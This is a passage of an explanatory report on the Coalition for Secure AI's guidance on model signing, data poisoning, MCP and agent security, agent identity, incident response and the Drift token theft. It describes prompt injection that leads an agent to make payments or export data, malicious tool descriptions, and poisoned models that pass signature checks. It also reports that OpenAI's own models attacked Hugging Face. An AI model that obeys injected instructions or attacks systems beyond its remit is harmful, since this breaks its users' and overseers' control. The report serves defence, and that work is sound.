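| Configuration | e25a | e25a | Matches |
| Tokenizer | 07fd | 07fd | Matches |

One mismatch is enough to reject the whole model. The attacker could try to hide the change by writing 3b07 into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid but would carry the wrong identity, so a retailer that didn't check whose signature it was would accept the altered model.

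Now suppose the attacker acts earlier and poisons the training data. Training produces weights with a hidden flaw and the hash 5d8e. Unaware of the flaw, the developer puts 5d8e in the manifest and signs it. The retailer downloads the weights and calculates the same hash. The signature is valid and the signer's identity is correct, so the poisoned model passes every check.

A signature therefore proves a file's origin and integrity, but not its safety. The check would still pass if the developer were dishonest, or if the signed file were a pickle containing malicious code. CoSAI (2025) predicts that signing will become as essential to AI as certificates are to secure websites. The comparison fits because a website's certificate shows which site a visitor has reached, but not whether its owner is honest.

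By the same reasoning, signing would have done little in the attacks of 2025 for anyone who had already decided to trust an unknown publisher's model, because that publisher could have signed it. Signing would have helped against the re-registered accounts, because the new holder of a name could not have produced the old owner's signature. Pinning would have helped there too. It means telling software to fetch the model with a particular hash instead of whatever model currently has a particular name, and it works even for unsigned models.

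### How many models carry signatures

In spring 2026, Srinivasan and Rao said that only models in NGC, Nvidia's online catalogue, and IBM's Granite models shipped with OMS signatures. Hugging Face did not require them. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed all of its own models published in NGC since March 2025. IBM is more tentative. Its *Signature verification* page calls signing "an experimental feature" that may change in ways that break existing uses.

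The count of two may be slightly low. OpenSSF reported in early 2026 that Cohere, as well as IBM, had adopted model signing, and credited the coalition's paper with helping adoption. OpenSSF has also described a trial with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site automatically signs models during upload. This is convenient for developers, but the signature cannot reveal tampering before upload.

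Progress has been slow. In October 2023 Google was already working to build signing into the main AI frameworks and to have model-sharing sites put a badge on signed models. More than two years later, OpenSSF still listed integration with more sites and frameworks as work to be done.

Srinivasan and Rao also said that nearly 45% of models still used pickle. They gave no source, but the number matches a finding by Kellas and colleagues, who looked at Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these contained a pickle model. If that is the source, the figure was a year old when Srinivasan and Rao used it, and it describes popular repositories, not all models. It also includes many repositories that offer SafeTensors. About 21% had only pickle, so their users had no safer version to choose.

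In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in 5,040 projects. Some of this use is harmless, as the model that appeared most often was a test file from Hugging Face itself. They then analysed 1,156 program files for recurring ways of using the models, and none of the patterns they found included checking a model's origin. Some developers had switched on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

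Nguyen and colleagues were looking for common habits, so they could have missed a rare project that checks its models, or a company that checks models before they reach its programmers. Most of the flagged models probably had no signature to verify. Still, the result suggests that signing more models would change little unless developers also started checking the signatures.

The coalition has not published a newer count of signed models. A company that wants some protection now can choose SafeTensors files, test a model in an isolated environment, record the hashes of the version it tested and keep that copy in an internal store. It can also sign the copy with its own key so that its other teams can identify the approved version. These steps would let the company notice if someone later swapped the model, but they would not uncover a hidden flaw that the tests missed.

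The coalition's next step is supposed to be the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (AIMM), which may supply the detail that the three levels lack. According to OpenSSF, coalition members began work on a more detailed set of levels after finishing the signing paper. The new levels would extend SLSA's to AI and could later connect with "AI-BOMs", lists of the components in an AI system. In July 2026 CoSAI (2026) listed AIMM among the guidance "coming soon", and it has not announced the model's release since. The June 2025 paper also promised a standard, machine-readable format for model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits. CoSAI's July list of publications did not include such a format.

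## Securing AI agents and responding to incidents

Signatures and safe file formats protect a model before anyone runs it. An AI agent also needs protection while it runs, because it combines three things that security teams usually try to keep separate. It reads text that strangers may have written, it holds credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems), and it takes actions. Instructions hidden in a customer's email can therefore cause the agent to make a payment or export data.

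Companies built their access controls mainly for employees, who log in once and then behave fairly predictably. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, work for several users at once and take different steps towards the same goal each time. Srinivasan and Rao point out that an agent often inherits all the access of the person who launched it, although nobody decided to grant it that much. Agents also work in long chains of steps, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a failure in one component can spread to the whole system.

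The coalition announced its fourth workstream on 26 June 2025. According to OASIS Open, the group was to develop security models and designs for AI agents as they became more capable and more common. Ian Molloy of IBM and Sarah Novotny, an independent consultant, led the group.

### Principles for designing an agent

CoSAI (2025) published three principles that July for people who build, buy or secure agents.

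*Agents should be human-governed and accountable.* CoSAI advises companies to set limits in advance, including actions the agent may never take, and to save human review for risky or unusual cases, because constant approval requests slow the agent down and tire people until they approve everything. The companies involved should also agree who is accountable for what before they choose a model.

*Agents should be bounded and resilient.* An agent should have access only to the data and tools its purpose requires. Its designers should assume that it will sometimes fail, and decide in advance whether it should stop or fall back to a few predictable functions when it does.

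*Agents should be transparent and verifiable.* A company should know where the agent's models, tools and data came from. It should also keep tamper-proof logs of what the agent read, planned and did.

For the retailer's chatbot, these principles might mean a cap on refunds, no access to payment cards and a record of every order it opens. The retailer has to work out these details itself, because the principles contain no figures or settings.

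### Connecting the agent to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The application that contains the model connects to MCP servers, each of which offers tools or data. The retailer might run one server for orders and use a courier's server for deliveries. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts the threats into twelve categories. The board approved the paper on 8 January, and OASIS Open (2026) announced it on 27 January.

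| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and authentication | An attacker poses as a legitimate agent |
| Access control | One customer can see another's records |
| Input validation | A tool runs a command hidden in its input |
| Boundary between data and instructions | The model obeys text in a document it reads |
| Data protection | Logs expose personal data |
| Integrity | Someone alters a tool after the company approved it |
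| Session and transport security | An attacker intercepts messages |
| Network isolation | A server meant for one computer accepts outside connections |
| Trust and privilege design | A developer relies on the model to use a powerful tool safely |
| Resource limits | An attacker runs up a huge bill |
| Supply chain and lifecycle | An employee installs an unapproved server |
| Logging and monitoring | Nobody can tell what the agent did |

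CoSAI counts "almost forty" individual threats, but its list has 34. Seven are specific to MCP, such as a tool description that contains malicious instructions. Eight are known threats that MCP changes or makes worse, including prompt injection. The other 19, more than half the list, are conventional threats that a competent web security team will recognise, such as stolen tokens. Some of the threats on the list have already caused harm. In May 2025 a flaw in the MCP service of Asana, which makes project-management software, let data leak between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them.

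Much of the advice concerns the tools. Each tool should have one narrow purpose and enforce its own limits, because an attacker may mislead the model. The retailer should give its chatbot a tool that fetches one order for the customer who is logged in, and not a tool that can run any database query. CoSAI also advises companies to do the following:

- Treat everything that an MCP server returns as untrusted.
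- Keep an inventory of servers and a list of approved ones.
- Run servers in isolation, without relying on ordinary containers as a strong barrier.
- Exchange a user's token for a narrower one instead of passing it on to other systems.

Some of CoSAI's advice is hard for small companies to follow. For example, it says that organisations "must" run MCP software in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the computer's administrator cannot read. That may suit a bank, but a small retailer could reasonably start with the cheaper controls. The paper names Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology, and one of the workstream's leads works for Intel, though this doesn't show that Intel shaped the advice.

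CoSAI released version 2.0 of the paper in September 2026. CoSAI promotes it as "a model you can actually audit against", which suggests that companies found the first version hard to audit against. Anyone starting now should use the newer version.

### Giving each agent its own identity

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (20 March 2026) explains how a company should decide what an agent may do and for whom. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for strong recommendations.

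An agent must have an identity separate from those of the people and systems it works for. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* gives the example of an agent that uses an engineer's login to make unauthorised changes to live systems, which the logs record under the engineer's name.

Credentials should cover only the current task and expire quickly, so that a thief has little time to use them. CoSAI calls this aim "zero standing privilege", meaning that an agent has no access when it has no task. When a user or agent delegates authority to another agent, CoSAI recommends a credential that lasts only seconds or minutes.

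Delegation needs its own rules because agents pass work to each other. A user might ask one agent to plan a trip, and that agent might ask another to book the hotel. Each credential should name both the user and the agent, so that the chain of delegation stays visible. Authority should narrow at each step, though the strict limit is that no party may pass on more than it has. If someone withdraws authority at one point in the chain, all the authority that depends on it should lapse too.

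CoSAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. It can read invoices and purchase orders and make small payments, but the payment system checks every payment itself. In a sample rule, the system accepts a payment only if:

- the agent is acting for an accounts analyst
- the amount is no more than 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- the risk score is below 70

An attacker who took control of the agent through prompt injection still could not use it to pay an unknown supplier.

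The controls become stricter as the agent's abilities and the sensitivity of its data increase. The retailer's chatbot can only read orders, but those orders are sensitive, so it needs credentials for each task and firm limits on whose data it can access. A chatbot that issued refunds would need the full set of controls, including human approval for critical actions. CoSAI suggests introducing the controls in stages. A company first registers its agents, ends shared accounts and logs what the agents do, then moves the riskier agents to short-lived tokens.

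The paper has some minor flaws. It tells companies to eliminate shared accounts but allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one. Its autonomy levels run from L0 to L5, like those in the Shared Responsibility Framework, but the two scales don't match, so a simple chatbot is at L1 on one and L0 on the other. The approval notice names only the Technical Steering Committee, although official guidance also needs the board's approval.

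A company also cannot manage agents it doesn't know about. Srinivasan and Rao describe employees who run personal agents on work laptops, where the agents can use whatever accounts are open in the browser. They agree with security firms that advise against this, but add that such advice "is not a control". They prefer to send every tool call through a gateway that the company controls. At least one coalition member sells this type of product.

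### Responding to an incident

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the usual stages of incident response to AI systems. The defenders workstream wrote the framework, and the workstream's leads said in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) that it would help organisations "move from theory to practice".

**Preparation.** The response team needs a list of models, datasets and system prompts, as well as the usual list of servers and programs. It also has to decide who can take a model offline. In CoSAI's sample plan, the incident commander is accountable for that decision and an AI engineer carries it out. The company should log prompts, outputs, model versions, retrieved documents and tool calls from the start. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators cannot rely on repeating the prompt to find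 out what happened.

**Detection and analysis.** Signs of an attack on an AI system may include a run of odd prompts, unusually heavy use of the model or a tool call the agent doesn't normally make. The attack may involve no malware and cause no crash. CoSAI suggests using AI to flag suspicious conversations and sift the evidence, but warns that attackers can target those tools too.

**Containment.** Depending on the system, the team might disable an agent's tools, clear a chatbot's memory or cut off a source of documents. It should first copy the memory, databases and model weights, because clearing them would destroy evidence.

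**Eradication and recovery.** Besides correcting the program's code, the team may have to remove poisoned data, rebuild the database that the system searches or return to an earlier model. It should then try to repeat the attack before restoring the service in stages.

CoSAI recommends that a company hold a review meeting within one or two weeks after an incident to look for causes without assigning blame. The company can use the findings to improve its tests and training data, and can report new attack methods to MITRE ATLAS.

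Detailed logs often contain personal information from prompts, and storing them costs money. CoSAI advises companies to add privacy controls and decide how long to keep the logs when they design the system. The framework's types of incident include biased decisions, deepfakes and AI-written phishing messages, all of which the charter excludes from the coalition's scope.

### The Drift theft

Drift is a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Srinivasan and Rao describe how attackers broke into Drift's platform in August 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections. Over ten days they copied data from more than 700 organisations, including support tickets, which they searched for passwords and keys to other systems. The victims included Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, both Premier Sponsors of the coalition at the time.

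The attackers stole refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without a new login. These tokens never expired, were not regularly replaced, and had no limits on scope. The attackers did not need to trick the chatbot's model, and their requests looked like Drift's normal traffic.

Most of the coalition's agent guidance came out after the theft. The table shows what effect each recommendation would probably have had, based on analysis rather than testing.

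| Recommendation | Probable effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each token to a secret key | Might have prevented the theft of data | A token would not work without the key, but the attackers might have stolen or used the key as well |
| Expire and replace tokens | Might have shortened it | Old tokens would have stopped working, but attackers still inside Drift could have taken new ones |
| Limit access to what the agent needs | Would have reduced the damage | Tokens that could not open support tickets would not have exposed the passwords in them |
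| Give the agent its own identity | Would not have stopped it | The attackers used Drift's identity |
| Prevent delegated authority from growing | Would not have stopped it | Drift already had all the access the attackers needed |
| Log every request | Would not have stopped it | Logs would have helped victims find out afterwards what they had lost |
| Watch for unusual behaviour | Might have revealed it | Large exports might have stood out, although the requests looked normal |
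| Prepare to revoke tokens quickly | Would have shortened it once someone noticed | A revoked token no longer opens anything |
| Defend against prompt injection, or sign models | Would not have stopped it | Nobody manipulated the model or its files |

CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026* recommends combining short-lived tokens with a key that ties each token to the program that requested it. This looks like the strongest of these measures, but the key would have had to protect the refresh tokens too. A customer could not have added it unless both Drift and Salesforce supported it.

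A customer could have narrowed Drift's access, kept passwords out of support tickets and listed its connections so that it could cut them off quickly. Srinivasan and Rao advise companies to make such a list within a week. Detecting the attack would have been harder for a customer, because a single company had little to notice if the attackers' queries really did follow Drift's usual pattern. Salesforce was better placed to detect it, because it could have compared activity across hundreds of customers' accounts.

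Srinivasan and Rao partly blame the ten-day delay on the lack of standard playbooks for monitoring agents' behaviour. The Incident Response Framework came out two months later with six sample playbooks. The playbook closest to the Drift case covers the abuse of stolen cloud credentials, while the other five deal with poisoned data, prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory.

### Does the guidance work?

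Srinivasan and Rao admit that the coalition's guidance on AI coding assistants is "principled rather than prescriptive". Project CodeGuard, a set of security skills for coding agents that works with any model, is more concrete. Cisco donated it to the coalition in February 2026, according to the reference page *CoSAI*. The coalition plans to have AI reviewers apply CodeGuard's rules to new code while people check the complex logic.

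The same description fits the July 2025 principles. The MCP and identity papers are more specific, but they leave many choices to the reader. For example, the identity paper calls for a limit on how many times agents can pass authority on, but each company chooses the number.

No independent body appears to have tested whether companies that follow the agent guidance or the Incident Response Framework suffer fewer or smaller incidents. The coalition also does not appear to have named a company that uses either. Outsiders have mostly commented on the guidance. Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem* credits the identity paper with setting out principles and design patterns, but does not present it as a solution to the problem. A guide from the AI Alliance calls the MCP paper "not optional reading", but one of the workstream's leads helped write that guide, and the AI Alliance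 now has a seat on the coalition's steering committee.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, offers companies a second opinion on MCP. It draws on problems seen in real deployments and concludes that security will depend on careful implementation, clearer specifications and thorough testing tools. This supports the coalition's general approach but doesn't show that its particular controls work.

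### What the defenders workstream promised

The defenders workstream set a more ambitious goal than incident response. CoSAI still says its framework "aims to scale investments and mitigation strategies" as AI models make major advances in hacking. The planned outputs on CoSAI's website include education about AI-driven attacks and the use of AI to find software flaws, recommendations for preventing abuse of public models, and guidance on building AI red teams.

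CoSAI's published work is mostly about protecting AI systems themselves. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, available by July 2025, assesses current defences and the main areas for investment. The Incident Response Framework followed that autumn, and the Shared Responsibility Framework in May 2026. These are useful to a company that runs AI, but much less so to a hospital or water company that needs to protect its ordinary computers from attackers who use AI.

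That second need became more urgent in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its hacking ability, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The workstream's next paper, *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, came out in September. CoSAI linked the paper's timing to events that summer and described the AI system as the newest kind of insider threat, so the paper is again about how a company controls its own AI. It was one of three publications CoSAI had listed in July as coming soon. The new MCP paper followed later in September, and CoSAI introduced AIMM, its maturity model for the AI supply chain, on 5 October.

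CoSAI has not announced a scheme that links defences or spending to what AI models can do. Such a scheme might set how much faster companies should fix software flaws once models can exploit them without help. CoSAI promised to update *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* continually, but its July 2026 list of the year's publications includes no new edition. The Open Secure AI Alliance is working more directly than CoSAI on defence against AI-assisted attackers.
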